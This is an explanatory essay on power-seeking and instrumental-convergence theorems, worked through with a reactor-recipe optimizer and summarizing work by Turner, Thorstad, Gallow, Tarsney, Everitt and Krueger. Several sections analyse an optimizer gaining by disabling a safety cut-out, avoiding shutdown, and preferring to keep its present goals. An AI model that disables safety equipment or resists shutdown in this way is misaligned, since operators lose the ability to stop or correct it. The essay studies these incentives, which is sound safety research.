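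Despite the paper's title, none of this is power-seeking, because all states in the bandit have the same POWER. Turner and Tadepalli show how far retargetability and power-seeking can diverge with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player can jump or move up, down, left or right. Suppose that the player dies unless the first move is down a ladder. If rewards are assigned to the first moves, then most permutations of those rewards favour one of the four moves that lead to death. If rewards are assigned to the situations the player can eventually reach, then most reward functions favour going down, because nearly all of those situations lie beyond the ladder.

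Turner and Tadepalli therefore include decision-making that is retargetable over actions instead of final outcomes in their list of cases where their results are not worrying. They call this "less concerning, but also less practically useful". The claim that it is less useful fits a video game better than a laboratory, because the whole task in the reactor is to find the right action.

### A step that cannot be undone

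The number of recipes matters only if an earlier choice determines how many are available. Suppose that before the first run, a robot fits the reactor with one of two permanent liners. The narrow liner allows only a new recipe, F, while the wide liner allows recipes A to E. Fitting a liner brings its own reward, perhaps from a test run, and the agent can then run any recipe the liner allows, any number of times.

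The agent's POWER is 5/6 with the wide liner in place, because it can choose the best of five recipes, and 1/2 with the narrow liner. Proposition 6.9 now applies in full. Swapping the liners with each other, and F with A, turns the single path behind the narrow liner into one of the paths behind the wide one. Only one action leads to each side, and the agent cannot come back. The wide liner's advantage is strict because recipes B to E have no counterpart behind the narrow one.

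This small addition is enough to create a tendency to keep options open, though its strength depends on the discount rate. The wide liner is better when

*R*(wide) − *R*(narrow) + γ/(1 − γ) · (*M* − *R*(F)) > 0,

where *M* is again the best reward among A to E. At γ = 0 only the difference between the liners' own rewards counts, and it is as likely to be positive as negative. As γ approaches 1, the recipes outweigh the liners. Any of the six recipes is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that it lies behind the wide liner is 5/6. For discount rates in between, integrating over uniform draws gives these figures:

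| γ | Draws of the rewards for which the wide liner is optimal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 0.8 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 83.1% |
| approaching 1 | 83.3% |

Most of the effect is already present at γ = 0.8, but the difference in POWER is ⅓ at every discount rate above 0. POWER measures what the agent would be able to do, and the discount rate determines how much that ability matters to its current choice.

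Turner and Tadepalli's theorem gives a similar ratio without assuming uniform draws. At γ = 1 only the final recipe counts, and each of the five recipes behind the wide liner can be swapped with F. So in every orbit, at least five times as many permutations favour the wide liner as the narrow one. With twenty recipes behind the wide liner, the ratio would be twenty to one. Retargetability was harmless in the bandit, but here it produces a tendency to keep options open, because the agent has to choose a liner before it can choose a recipe.

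The algorithm also has to be good enough to discover what each option leads to. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm. It never learned to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so changing the rewards in the other rooms could not make it go there. An optimizer whose software treats fitting the liner as routine set-up, and never compares the two liners, will likewise show no preference for the wide one.

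The tendency also need not hold for the objective in use. With the wide liner, the best yield is 74%, from recipe D. If F yields 80%, an agent with a long campaign ahead should fit the narrow liner and give up the other five recipes for good. If F yields 72%, the wide liner yields two percentage points more per run, but an agent that already knows the yields gets no benefit from the four recipes other than D.

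### How quickly the agent can go back

Now suppose that the robot can exchange either liner for the other in a single step. The gap in POWER between the liners is at most 1 − γ, by Turner and colleagues' Proposition 5.5, which applies to states that lead to each other in one step. The gap was ⅓ without the exchange, and at γ = 0.9 it is at most 0.1 with it. An agent that starts with the wrong liner loses one step, and because POWER is an average per step, that loss is negligible for a patient agent. At γ = 0.5 the bound is 0.5, which doesn't rule out a gap of ⅓.

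If changing liners took no time, F would be a sixth recipe, available after every run. The reactor would be a bandit again, with a POWER of 6/7 in every state.

Real changeovers take longer than one step. The reasoning behind Proposition 5.5 extends to a return that takes *k* steps and gives a bound of 1 − γ^*k*. Suppose the wide liner is now permanent, but the agent can remove the narrow liner and return to the original choice by running a 50-step cleaning cycle, during which it earns nothing. At γ = 0.9 the bound is above 0.99, which is too loose to be useful, so we have to calculate POWER directly. It is about 0.50 with the narrow liner and 0.83 with the wide one, almost the same as when the agent could not return. At γ = 0.999 it is about 0.82 with the narrow liner, and the gap has almost closed.

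This case shows why a failed condition proves nothing. The agent can return to its starting point from the narrow side, just as it can return to state A in the bandit, so the first conclusion of Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply. Yet at γ = 0.9 the wide liner clearly has more POWER. A laboratory therefore has to consider both whether a step is reversible and how long the reversal takes compared with how far ahead the agent's objective extends.

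### An off switch

Suppose the earlier example with five recipes and no liners also has a permanent Off state that the agent can enter after any run. After each recipe, the agent can reach all six states in one step and stay in any of them, so its POWER is 6/7, or about 0.86. In Off, its POWER is ½. Switching off therefore reduces POWER more than choosing the narrow liner did.

Under uniform rewards and at every discount rate, Off is still the best choice with probability 1/6, the same as each recipe. This would also be true if the agent could leave Off, because an agent that knows the rewards goes straight to the best state and stays there. It enters Off only if Off is best, and then it has no reason to leave. Making Off absorbing lowers its POWER but doesn't change any decision. The agent stays on in five cases out of six only because there are five recipes and one Off, the same arithmetic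 as in the retargetability result.

So far the agent operates the switch itself. The usual worry is that it will try to stop somebody else from operating the switch, which it can do only if one of its actions affects whether the switch-off happens. Suppose a safety cut-out ends the campaign with 5% probability after every run, whatever the recipe. The agent expects fewer runs, but D is still the best recipe for each of them.

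Suppose instead that only recipe D, which runs hot, can trip the cut-out. D still yields 74% and A still yields 71%. An optimizer that ran D every time would get through about 20 of its 100 runs, for a total of roughly 1,470 percentage points. If it ran A every time, it would collect 7,100. The best plan is to run A 99 times and then D once, which brings the expected total to 7,103. D's three extra points are worth the risk only if they exceed 5% of the yield still to come, which happens only on the last run.

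The objective is total yield and contains no term for staying on. But because one arm affects the length of the campaign, an agent that plans ahead has a reason to avoid shutdown. Here that suits the operators, who don't want the cut-out to trip either. But suppose the optimizer had a sixth action that disabled the cut-out and used up a whole run without any yield. It could then run D 99 times without risking shutdown, for a total of 7,326, so disabling the cut-out would gain it 223 points. An ordinary experiment optimizer has no such action, and that protects the operators more reliably than anything in the objective.

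### Why counting options is not enough

For the off switch, we could have counted reachable states instead of computing POWER. The agent can reach six states in one step from a recipe, but only one from Off. Empowerment, an older measure, is the logarithm of this count in a deterministic environment, so it is about 2.6 bits after a recipe and 0 bits in Off. In the plain bandit, empowerment is the same for all five recipes. In both cases it gives the same ranking as POWER.

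Counting reachable states and calculating POWER give different results when a choice at one step restricts the next. We can adapt an abstract example from Turner and colleagues to two laboratories. Each picks solvent X or Y for the first run and then a hot or cold setting for all later runs. In the first laboratory the two choices are independent, while in the second X allows only the hot setting and Y only the cold. Both can reach two states after one step and two after two steps, so the counts are equal. But the first laboratory can have its preferred solvent and temperature, and the second may have to give up one to get the other. Under uniform rewards and γ = 0.5, POWER before the first run is 0.67 in the first laboratory and 0.62 in the second.

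Counting also requires choosing a number of steps, and the answer may depend on that choice. Turner and colleagues describe a state whose count alternates between one value for even numbers of steps and another for odd numbers, so it never converges however far ahead one looks.

### Dreamland

Both POWER and the counts of reward functions depend on what we treat as a separate state, and Thorstad bases an objection on this in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. In the environment with two rooms and a shutdown state, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave it, and in each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so by Proposition 6.9 most reward functions make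 it optimal to enter Dreamland.

We can reproduce the effect in the reactor by replacing Off with 20 standby modes that differ only in what they show on the screen. There are then 25 states, and under uniform rewards the best one is a standby mode with probability 80%. With a single Off state, Off was best with probability 17%.

Thorstad presents defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. They could accept that agents would tend to go to Dreamland, but then telling the agents about Dreamland would be a simple remedy for the danger. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and would value them alike. Thorstad is sympathetic to this reply, but defenders who make it give up the method of counting states that made shutdown look unlikely.

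In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner answers an earlier version of the worry, in which a single end state "really" consists of a million states that only look alike to us. Turner once thought that the theorems depended on such modelling choices but later rejected the idea. Engineers who build an agent have to decide what information goes into its policy and what actions come out, and these encodings, together with the way the task works, determine the states. In Pac-Man, for example, it is a fact about the encoding that being caught by the red ghost does not correspond to an astronomical number of different states. If it did, Turner agrees, optimal policies really would tend to get caught at once.

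This answers the charge of subjectivity but leaves Thorstad's dilemma mostly intact. Even if the 20 standby modes are real, with 20 different codes going into the software, they all yield nothing, so adding them wouldn't make an optimizer that maximizes yield any more likely to switch off. The simple remedy fails because, as Thorstad argued, counting states is a poor way to predict what an agent with a realistic objective will do. The results with actual yields, such as the 223 points for disabling the cut-out, don't rely on a count and are not affected.

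The bandit result is also more robust. However finely we divide the reactor's states, they all have the same POWER as long as each action has the same effect in every state. A state that includes a record of the past would break this condition. *MDPs are not subjective* quotes a critic who imagines a student writing up every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the blog is part of the state, no two histories lead to the same state, and the environment becomes an endlessly branching tree.

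Laboratories do keep such records. If we counted the logbook as part of the state, no changeover would be reversible, because the logbook never returns to an earlier version. The five-recipe reactor would still have the same five continuations after every history, so under independent, identically distributed rewards no recipe would gain the agent any POWER. By Turner's test, whether the logbook belongs in the state depends on what the software takes as input. An experiment optimizer does take its past results as input. The calculations so far have avoided this complication by assuming that the agent already knows the yields.

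### A harmful recipe

All the recipes have equal POWER, but they may not be equally safe. Suppose recipe D releases a toxic gas through the vent, the objective is yield, and nobody measures the gas. The optimizer will settle on D because a yield of 74 is higher than 71, and will run it for most of the campaign. This can happen without any incentive to seek power, because the objective leaves out the gas.

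Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes a similar failure in a factory, where a robot with a badly specified reward breaks expensive equipment. The designers correct the reward immediately, but the equipment is already broken. Correction is easier in the bandit, where the chemist can strike D off the list or subtract ten points from its score, and A will be the best recipe from the next run on. Nothing the optimizer did in earlier runs lets it resist. Turner argues that switching off a very intelligent agent might not work, because the agent would have foreseen the attempt and prepared for it. An optimizer that can only choose among five recipes cannot prepare. The gas from the earlier runs has still escaped. If D had damaged the reactor, the other recipes would have lower yields from then on, and choosing a recipe would no longer be a bandit problem.

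Turner's thesis develops a safeguard called attainable utility preservation, which rewards an agent for completing its task and penalizes it for changing its ability to complete a range of other tasks. This could help with the robot, since a factory with broken equipment is worse for almost any purpose. It would not help with the gas. In a bandit, every recipe leaves the agent with the same options, so a penalty for changing those options would be the same for D as for a clean recipe. To stop the optimizer from running D, somebody has to either measure the gas and include it in the objective or remove D from the list.

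## One choice or many: when a sequence can be rewritten as a single decision

In the example with permanent liners, the agent had a reason to keep its options open because it chose a liner before it chose a recipe. But the number of decisions in a problem depends partly on how we describe it. We can turn any finite sequence of choices into a single choice by letting the agent pick a complete policy at the start. So software that makes only one decision may still have an incentive to keep its options open.

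### Policies as arms

In a two-step campaign, the robot first fits a liner and makes a test run with it, and then the reactor makes one run of a recipe that the liner allows. Suppose the test run yields 60% with the narrow liner and 55% with the wide one, recipe F yields 65%, and recipes A to E yield the same as before. The agent maximizes the total yield of the two runs, without discounting.

To solve this as a sequence, we start from the last step. With the narrow liner, the agent can only run F, for a total of 60 + 65 = 125. With the wide liner, its best recipe is D, for a total of 55 + 74 = 129. It should therefore fit the wide liner, giving up five points on the test run to be able to run D.

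To solve it as a single choice, we list the complete plans:

| Plan | Total yield (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Narrow liner, then F | 125 |
| Wide liner, then A | 126 |
| Wide liner, then B | 119 |
| Wide liner, then C | 113 |
| Wide liner, then D | 129 |
| Wide liner, then E | 105 |

The agent reaches the same answer by comparing six numbers. If technicians set up a fresh reactor after every campaign and the agent picks one plan each time, it faces a six-armed bandit in which every arm leads back to the same state and therefore the same POWER. By Turner and colleagues' definition, an agent that decides step by step seeks POWER when it fits the wide liner, but an agent that picks from the list does not, even though both do the same thing to the reactor.

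Rewriting a problem this way is routine. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) restrict their analysis to single decisions and point out that these can represent a bandit, a contextual bandit or the choice of a policy in an MDP.

The list gets long, however, once later choices may depend on earlier results. Suppose the agent has five recipes and learns after each run only whether the yield was good or poor. For two runs, it needs a first recipe and a second recipe for each possible result, which makes 5 × 5² = 125 policies. For three runs, there are 5⁷ = 78,125. For 100 runs, the number of policies has almost 10³⁰ digits. A laboratory can't treat all of these as arms, but it can offer a small selection.

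### When a recipe is a program

A laboratory does this whenever its "recipe" is a controller, a program that reads sensors and adjusts the equipment during the run. A common type of temperature controller has three settings, which determine how strongly the heater responds to the current temperature error, the error accumulated so far, and how fast the error is changing. An experiment optimizer can tune these three numbers just as it would tune a gas flow. It proposes the settings, the controller makes perhaps thousands of adjustments, and the optimizer receives a single yield at the end.

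Suppose overheating trips a cut-out that ends the run early. Settings that let the temperature overshoot then score badly, so the optimizer moves towards gentler ones. The tuned controller avoids shutdown, although neither the surrogate nor the acquisition function contains a variable for it.

The operators would be pleased in this case, but they might not be if the programs could do more. For example, each arm could be a program for a whole campaign of 100 runs in which, as before, only recipe D can trip the cut-out. One program always runs D (an expected total of about 1,470), another runs A until the last run and then D (7,103), and a third disables the cut-out before running D (7,326).

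Technicians restore the cut-out after every campaign, so no pull affects the next one and the optimizer has a true bandit problem. Any good bandit algorithm will eventually settle on the program that disables the cut-out. It only has to compare average totals, and needs neither lookahead nor a model of the cut-out. This holds whether a person, a random generator or a language-model planner wrote the program.

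The second premise of the bandit argument can therefore hold for a system that disables its own safety equipment. The argument also needs the condition that no single pull contains acts that gain or keep options. Five fixed recipes meet this condition. So does a controller that can only turn a heater up and down, except that it can keep options by keeping the reactor cool enough to stay on. A general programming language with access to the laboratory's equipment doesn't. A safety reviewer of such a laboratory would learn more from the commands that programs may contain than from the algorithm that chooses among the programs.

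### Control incentives inside a single decision

Everitt, Carey and colleagues give a way to look for means to an end within one decision. They draw the problem as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show what can affect what. It has a decision node, one or more utility nodes for what the agent maximizes, and nodes for everything in between. They then ask whether the agent would benefit from using its decision to control some variable *X*.

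To make this exact, they imagine that the agent takes its optimal decision, but that *X* takes the value it would have had under a different decision *d*. There is an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy, this substitution can change the expected utility:

E[*U* with *X* as it would be under *d*] ≠ E[*U*].

In the example above, *X* is the run after which the cut-out ends the campaign. The optimal program disables the cut-out and has an expected total of 7,326. If the program stayed the same but *X* took the value it would have had if the reactor had simply run D with the cut-out working, about 20 on average, the expected total would fall to about 1,400. There is therefore an instrumental control incentive on the cut-out.

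By contrast, the optimizer has no control incentive on the toxic gas that recipe D releases through the vent, even though its best choice always releases that gas. If we keep the recipe and replace only the gas with what another recipe would have released, the yield stays the same. The definition of a control incentive deliberately excludes side effects like this one.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a single-decision diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on *X* if and only if a directed path leads from the decision through *X* to a utility node. Their main example is a system that recommends posts to maximize clicks. The posts can affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may gain by shifting those opinions. The user's original opinions also affect the clicks, so the system would benefit from being able to change them, a property called value of control.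 But there is no instrumental control incentive on them, because the system cannot change them.

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions no longer raises the reward. A laboratory could similarly score a program by its average yield per completed run instead of its total. Disabling the cut-out would then gain nothing, because a longer campaign would not raise the score. But the optimizer would also stop avoiding the cut-out, and would run D until the cut-out tripped.

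The criterion covers far more than power. Even in the five-recipe reactor, the recipe affects the temperature and the temperature affects the yield, so the diagram allows for a control incentive on the temperature. Controlling the temperature is an ordinary part of making a product. A path through the cut-out looks the same in the diagram as a path through the temperature, so we have to know what the nodes stand for to see that only the cut-out determines whether later runs take place. A path also doesn't guarantee an incentive, because the effect along it might be zero. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use diagrams only to rule out instrumental goals.

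Software can also have an incentive to do something without intending to do it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, from control incentives, which concern whether optimal policies benefit from controlling a variable. The bandit algorithm above disables the cut-out, but it has only a list of average totals, so it is hard to see how it could intend to.

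### Which biases need a later choice

The examples so far have known objectives. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what we could predict about an agent whose desires we know nothing about, and treats single choices separately from sequences. The agent, called Sia, assigns a number to each "world", a complete way things might turn out. Gallow draws these numbers independently at random, from distributions that have the same mean and are symmetric about it.

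Under these assumptions, for any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. With three or more acts, a bias can appear. Sia's expected utility for an act is the average of its desires for the worlds that might result, weighted by their probabilities. If the desires come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then our uncertainty about this average has standard deviation

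σ · √(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …),

where *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities of the worlds. The square root is 1 for an act with a certain outcome and smaller for an act that leaves more to chance.

Suppose that one recipe always gives the same product, another gives either of two products with equal probability, and a third gives any of four with equal probability. The square roots of their summed squared probabilities are 1, 0.71 and 0.5. If all the products are different, the recipes are best for 38%, 33% and 29% of random desires. An average over four products tends to be middling, so the least predictable recipe is the least likely to be the best or the worst. Gallow also proves that each of *n* acts is best with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, or 25% when there are three.

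These results require what Gallow calls a "grand world" decision, in which the description of a world includes which act Sia chose. Otherwise, an act with an uncertain outcome might never be the unique best. For example, if Sia can get any product for certain, it has nothing to gain from a lottery over the same products, unless it cares about not knowing in advance which one it will get.

The bias towards predictable acts doesn't depend on a later choice, so it can appear in a bandit problem, but it isn't a bias towards power. Gallow sees no reason why gathering resources or improving one's own reasoning should leave less to chance. He suggests that self-improvement may leave more to chance, since an agent can't easily foresee what it will choose once it is smarter.

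Two other biases arise only when there is a later choice. One is a bias towards keeping options open. In Gallow's example, Sia is offered a different prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait. With six prizes and independent, identically distributed desires, today's prize is the best of the six with probability 1/6, so Sia waits with probability 5/6, the same probability as for the wide liner when only the final recipe counts.

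The other bias favours keeping one's present desires. Suppose Sia can keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make it choose *a*. Even if Sia cares whether its desires change, there are two possible outcomes if it keeps them and one if it doesn't. If the values Sia assigns to these outcomes are drawn from identical distributions, there is a ⅔ probability that the best outcome involves keeping its desires. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. An agent that gives up a goal doesn't fail to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. This objection doesn't change the ⅔ figure, since Sia compares the three outcomes before any change, using its present desires.

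A bias towards options can also work against survival. In Gallow's example, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If Sia survives, Sia gets the same choice again. Only one plan begins with the safe option and many begin with roulette, so a Sia with random desires will probably play roulette.

These biases are consistent with the result that any two acts are equally likely to be preferred. If Sia treats a whole plan as one act, the result applies to plans. In the reactor, each of the five plans that begin with the wide liner, such as "wide liner, then A", beats "narrow liner, then F" for half of all random desires. Yet the best of the six plans begins with the wide liner five times out of six, because five plans share that first step and no plan is favoured over another.

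A commenter on *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow's earlier draft, objected that the single-choice model leaves out the point of instrumental convergence, which is getting into a better position for later. The commenter proposed a world of 1,000 numbers that changes over a million steps, and agents with random goals over its entire history. The commenter expected most such agents to start by improving technology or gathering resources, which would make their later actions more effective, but gave no proof. This is a fair criticism of the single-choice results taken alone. Gallow's analysis of sequences includes a bias towards later choices, but it doesn't cover the case where the number of later choices stays the same and each becomes more effective.

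Rewriting a sequence as one choice also assumes that the agent will carry out its plan. Philosophers call an agent resolute if it picks the best plan and sticks to it, and sophisticated if it first predicts what it will want to do later and takes that as given. Gallow uses a puzzle to show that the two kinds of agent can act differently. A perfect predictor has given Sia 100 paperclips if it foresaw that Sia would later hand one back. Before deciding whether to hand one back, Sia can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction. A sophisticated Sia that judges acts by what they would reveal about the prediction gives up the 90, because it knows that it would keep the last paperclip if it learned the prediction. It then hands one back and ends up with 9. A resolute Sia keeps the 90, hands back one paperclip as planned, and ends up with 99.

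In a chemical reactor, no predictor anticipates the agent's choices, and with a fixed objective resolute and sophisticated agents choose equally well. A program loaded into a controller is resolute by construction, since it follows its instructions even if recalculating partway through would favor a different action.

### Three strengths of convergence

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defines power by treating a sequence of decisions as a single choice of strategy. Each strategy for a decision tree gives every final outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this assignment of probabilities a lottery. A position in the tree therefore offers the agent a set of lotteries, one for each strategy it could follow from there. An agent has more power when this set is larger, and Tarsney considers several meanings of "larger".

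The agent's goals come from a random distribution that favours no outcome over any other, excludes no range of possible goals, and gives zero probability to being indifferent between all outcomes. Suppose this agent chooses between two positions, and some ranking places one above the other. The ranking is

- weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher position;
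- strictly convergent if it is always more likely to do so;
- absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1.

The reactor illustrates the differences if we treat the final recipe as the outcome. Suppose the wide liner also allowed F. It would then allow every recipe the narrow liner does and more, and Tarsney proves that this kind of inclusion is strictly convergent. An agent whose favourite is among A to E needs the wide liner, and one whose favourite is F can toss a coin, so agents choose the wide liner 11 times out of 12.

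For absolute convergence, the larger set must extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. Suppose a robot runs the requested recipe 80% of the time and otherwise runs one of the other four at random, and servicing raises the 80% to 90%. Every agent that isn't indifferent between the recipes prefers the serviced robot and will give up something for it. With the actual yields, servicing raises the expected yield from 71.35% to 72.68% per run. In a campaign of 100 runs, servicing is therefore worth giving up one run, but not two.

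The original liners have no recipes in common, so the wide liner offers only a relabelled copy of what the narrow one does, plus extras. In general this guarantees only weak convergence, because the extras may be useless. Tarsney gives an example with three outcomes. One path leads to them with probabilities ½, ⅓ and ⅙. The other path offers a choice between ⅓, ½, ⅙ and ⅙, ⅔, ⅙. It contains a relabelled copy of the first path and an additional lottery, but the agent takes it only if it prefers the second outcome to the first, which has probability ½. (Strict convergence returns if the copy lies entirely in the interior of the larger set.)

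Many choices have no ranking of this kind. Suppose one machine lets the agent exclude one of five recipes and then runs one of the other four at random, while a second machine runs a recipe of the agent's choice with probability 3/7 and each of the others with probability 1/7. An agent that is happy with every recipe but one prefers the first machine, because it is certain to get a recipe it likes, whereas the second gives it one with probability 6/7. An agent that is happy with only one recipe prefers the second machine, which runs that recipe with probability 3/7 rather than 1/4. Which machine a random agent is more likely to choose depends on how many agents of each type there are. Tarsney proves that, as a result, no complete ranking of positions by power can be even weakly convergent.

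For this reason, Tarsney expects convergence to predict behaviour mainly when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty or close to it. An agent with nearly any goal has reason to seek such power, unless getting it requires too great a sacrifice or the alternative is already very good. Convergence may predict little in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things worth having.

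Applying this to the five-recipe reactor is a little odd. If the outcome is just which recipe runs next, the agent already has absolute power on every run, since it can run any of the five with certainty, so it doesn't seek more. If the outcomes included what happens to the laboratory's budget or its cut-out, the same agent would have very little power.

### A log of every action

In 2021, Turner and a commenter called Ofer also debated what counts as an outcome. Turner quotes Ofer's unread blog in *MDPs are not subjective*. The exchange began in the comments on an earlier copy of that post, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*.

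Ofer described a chatbot that acts as a salesperson. If the state is all the text so far, and the chatbot can keep writing after the customer closes the browser, every state has the same number of continuations. If rewards are also independent and identically distributed, every state has the same POWER. Turner agreed and concluded that most goals in this environment favour no particular kind of text. The agent "just puts a string in slot t at time t", and nothing that happens in the world affects its ability to do so.

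An optimizer that enters one recipe in each slot of a campaign fits this description exactly, so this is the bandit argument in another setting. Ofer's reply, which applies to both settings, is that if the goal is the money the customer pays, the best text might be one that manipulates the customer or takes over computers. Turner answered that Ofer had switched from a model of the text to a model of the world, and that one goal favouring a takeover doesn't mean most goals tend to favour one.

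Ofer then generalized the example to any environment in which the agent always has the same number of actions. Adding a log that records every action and affects nothing else turns such an environment into a regular tree, as the unread blog did. Every state in the tree has the same number of branches, so POWER is equal everywhere. Ofer found it absurd that such a trivial addition could make instrumental convergence disappear.

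A small machine makes the effect visible. The agent first decides whether to leave the machine on or switch it off for good, and then presses button A or button B twice. If the machine is on, each press puts a bottle of that product on a shelf. If it is off, the buttons do nothing, but the log still records the presses. Now suppose we draw goals at random, by giving an independent value to each final outcome that the goals can tell apart:

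| What goals can tell apart | Outcomes if left on | Outcomes if switched off | Random goals that favour leaving it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry in the log | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Which bottles are on the shelf | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Only how many bottles there are | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The machine is the same in every row. Only the outcomes that goals distinguish have changed.

Turner's reply was about this change. If we carry the original goals over to the environment with the log, they ignore the log, which is unusual for goals in that environment. The agent behaves as before under these goals, so any result about them still holds. Drawing rewards independently for every entry in the log replaces them with a much larger class of goals. For any sequence of actions, this class includes a goal that rewards it, for example by giving a reward of 1 if the log begins with that sequence and 0 otherwise.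 Unsurprisingly, the class as a whole favours no particular behaviour. Turner cited Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, who had pointed out that even a robot that twitches constantly is maximizing some utility function over histories.

Ofer answered that AI systems are unlikely to have goals drawn evenly from this larger class. Ofer argued that we should give more weight to goals with short descriptions, and that few goals that depend on the log have one. Turner replied that many simple goals do depend on the log, so it wasn't obvious that this weighting would have the intended effect.

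Ofer also denied that logs are artificial. A security camera whose recordings are part of the state keeps a record of what a robot does. More generally, if the laws of nature are deterministic and reversible, we could in principle work out the past from the present state, so the present state serves as a log. Turner objected that a camera stops recording the agent's choices when the robot is destroyed, whereas the log would have to keep recording a dead agent's choices. Ofer suggested imagining instead that the robot is shut in a small box, where it could still move and be recorded but would lose nearly all its influence on the rest of the world.

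The camera makes it harder to dismiss the log as a trick, but it doesn't undermine Turner's main point. A robot whose goal concerns the world outside the box still has a reason to stay out of the box, however many distinct recordings it could make inside. Turner and Ofer largely agree about the mathematics, including that POWER depends on the distribution of goals. They disagree about whether "most goals" should mean most of the goals that a state description can express or most of the goals that systems are likely to have. The second reading, Ofer's, is more useful for predicting what a laboratory will do, but it requires evidence about which goals are likely, and no theorem provides that.

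### Which outcomes the objective distinguishes

Another commenter on Turner's post argued that someone still has to choose what information the agent receives, and that the choice is subjective. For example, one could describe Pac-Man with only three states: the start, being caught by a ghost, and living happily ever after. Avoiding the ghost would then keep no extra options open. Turner accepted that more than one description is possible, and proposed working out the theory's prediction for each design engineers might actually build, together with the goals they would probably give it.

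In a laboratory, an experiment optimizer may receive the full record of its past experiments even though its objective distinguishes outcomes only by yield. Such an optimizer can have an incentive to keep its equipment running even if the record makes POWER equal in every state. In the example of the machine with two buttons, POWER with the full log is the same whether the machine is on or off. But for a goal that counts bottles, being on is worth two bottles and being off is worth none. POWER is equal only because it is an average over goals, and other goals, which favour particular presses on a dead machine, offset this one.

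The five-recipe reactor passes a stricter test because, under each individual reward function, its best attainable future is equally good from every state. The bandit argument needs this property, and a laboratory that lacks it cannot gain it by keeping a log.

However, a problem can stop being a bandit problem if its objective depends on the past. Suppose a customer orders 20 bottles from each of the five recipes and pays nothing for extras. After 20 bottles from recipe D, another one is worthless, so what the optimizer has already made affects what it can still earn. Although the reactor still cleans itself completely and offers the same five recipes on every run, the state for this objective includes the bottles already made, so choosing the next recipe is no longer a bandit problem.

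## A short-sighted learner is not a stateless world

A chemist could still run an ordinary bandit algorithm on that customer's order. The algorithm would compare the recipes' average payoffs and ignore the bottles already made. So someone who says an optimizer "is only a bandit" may mean either that no run in the laboratory changes what later runs can achieve, or that the software scores each choice by the next result and disregards whatever comes after. Such software is myopic, and it may be running a laboratory in which every run has lasting effects.

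The five-recipe reactor illustrates each combination, with or without the cut-out that ends the campaign if recipe D trips it. The totals are in percentage points and assume that the software has access to the average yields.

| | No run affects later runs | Recipe D can trip the cut-out |
|---|---|---|
| Software considers only the next run | Runs D every time (7,400) | Runs D until the cut-out trips (about 1,470) |
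| Software plans the whole campaign | Runs D every time (7,400) | Runs A 99 times, then D (7,103), or disables the cut-out if it can (7,326) |

When no run affects later runs, there is no incentive to protect the campaign, and planning ahead changes nothing. When D can trip the cut-out, there is a large incentive, but the myopic program doesn't act on it, because D beats A on the next run and disabling the cut-out would mean losing a run's yield. The program behaves the same way with either reactor during its first few runs, so an observer can't tell from that behaviour whether the incentive exists.

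Expected improvement is myopic in this sense, although some acquisition functions look several experiments ahead. The robot that mixed food colouring combined a myopic rule with a nearly stateless task, since each mixture went into a clean well. No change of software can create an incentive to keep options open in a laboratory that really is stateless, but if the laboratory has state and only its software is myopic, training or tuning that software differently might create one.

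Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) were the first to study this experimentally, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up that behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. In the reactor with the cut-out, the incentive to protect the campaign is present but hidden from the myopic program.

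Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own future data. For example, a news recommender can improve its accuracy by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Data can also drift for outside reasons, as when a crash-prediction system trained in summer is first used in snow. *Learning under Distributional Drift* (Zaichyk, 2025) includes both kinds of drift in a single measure of how far the data have moved.

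### A game against one's own past

Krueger and colleagues built a very small test based on the prisoner's dilemma. At each step an agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on this choice and its previous one.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always increases the reward on the current step by ½ and reduces the reward on the next step by 1. An agent that always defects averages −½, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The agent cannot observe its previous choice. With a discount rate of 0 it should defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates. The test checks whether an algorithm is as short-sighted as its designer intended, so an agent can fail even though it earns more in the long run.

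The basic learners used REINFORCE, a method that makes an action more likely when a good reward follows it, and they almost always passed.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training. Many learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the game. After every *T* steps, the outer loop replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts every learner's learning rate. Each learner still had a discount rate of 0, and the outer loop ranked it only by its reward on the last step of the interval. Yet in large populations, many learners ended up cooperating. Cooperation was more common in populations of 100 or 1,000 than in populations of 10, and more common when *T* was small.

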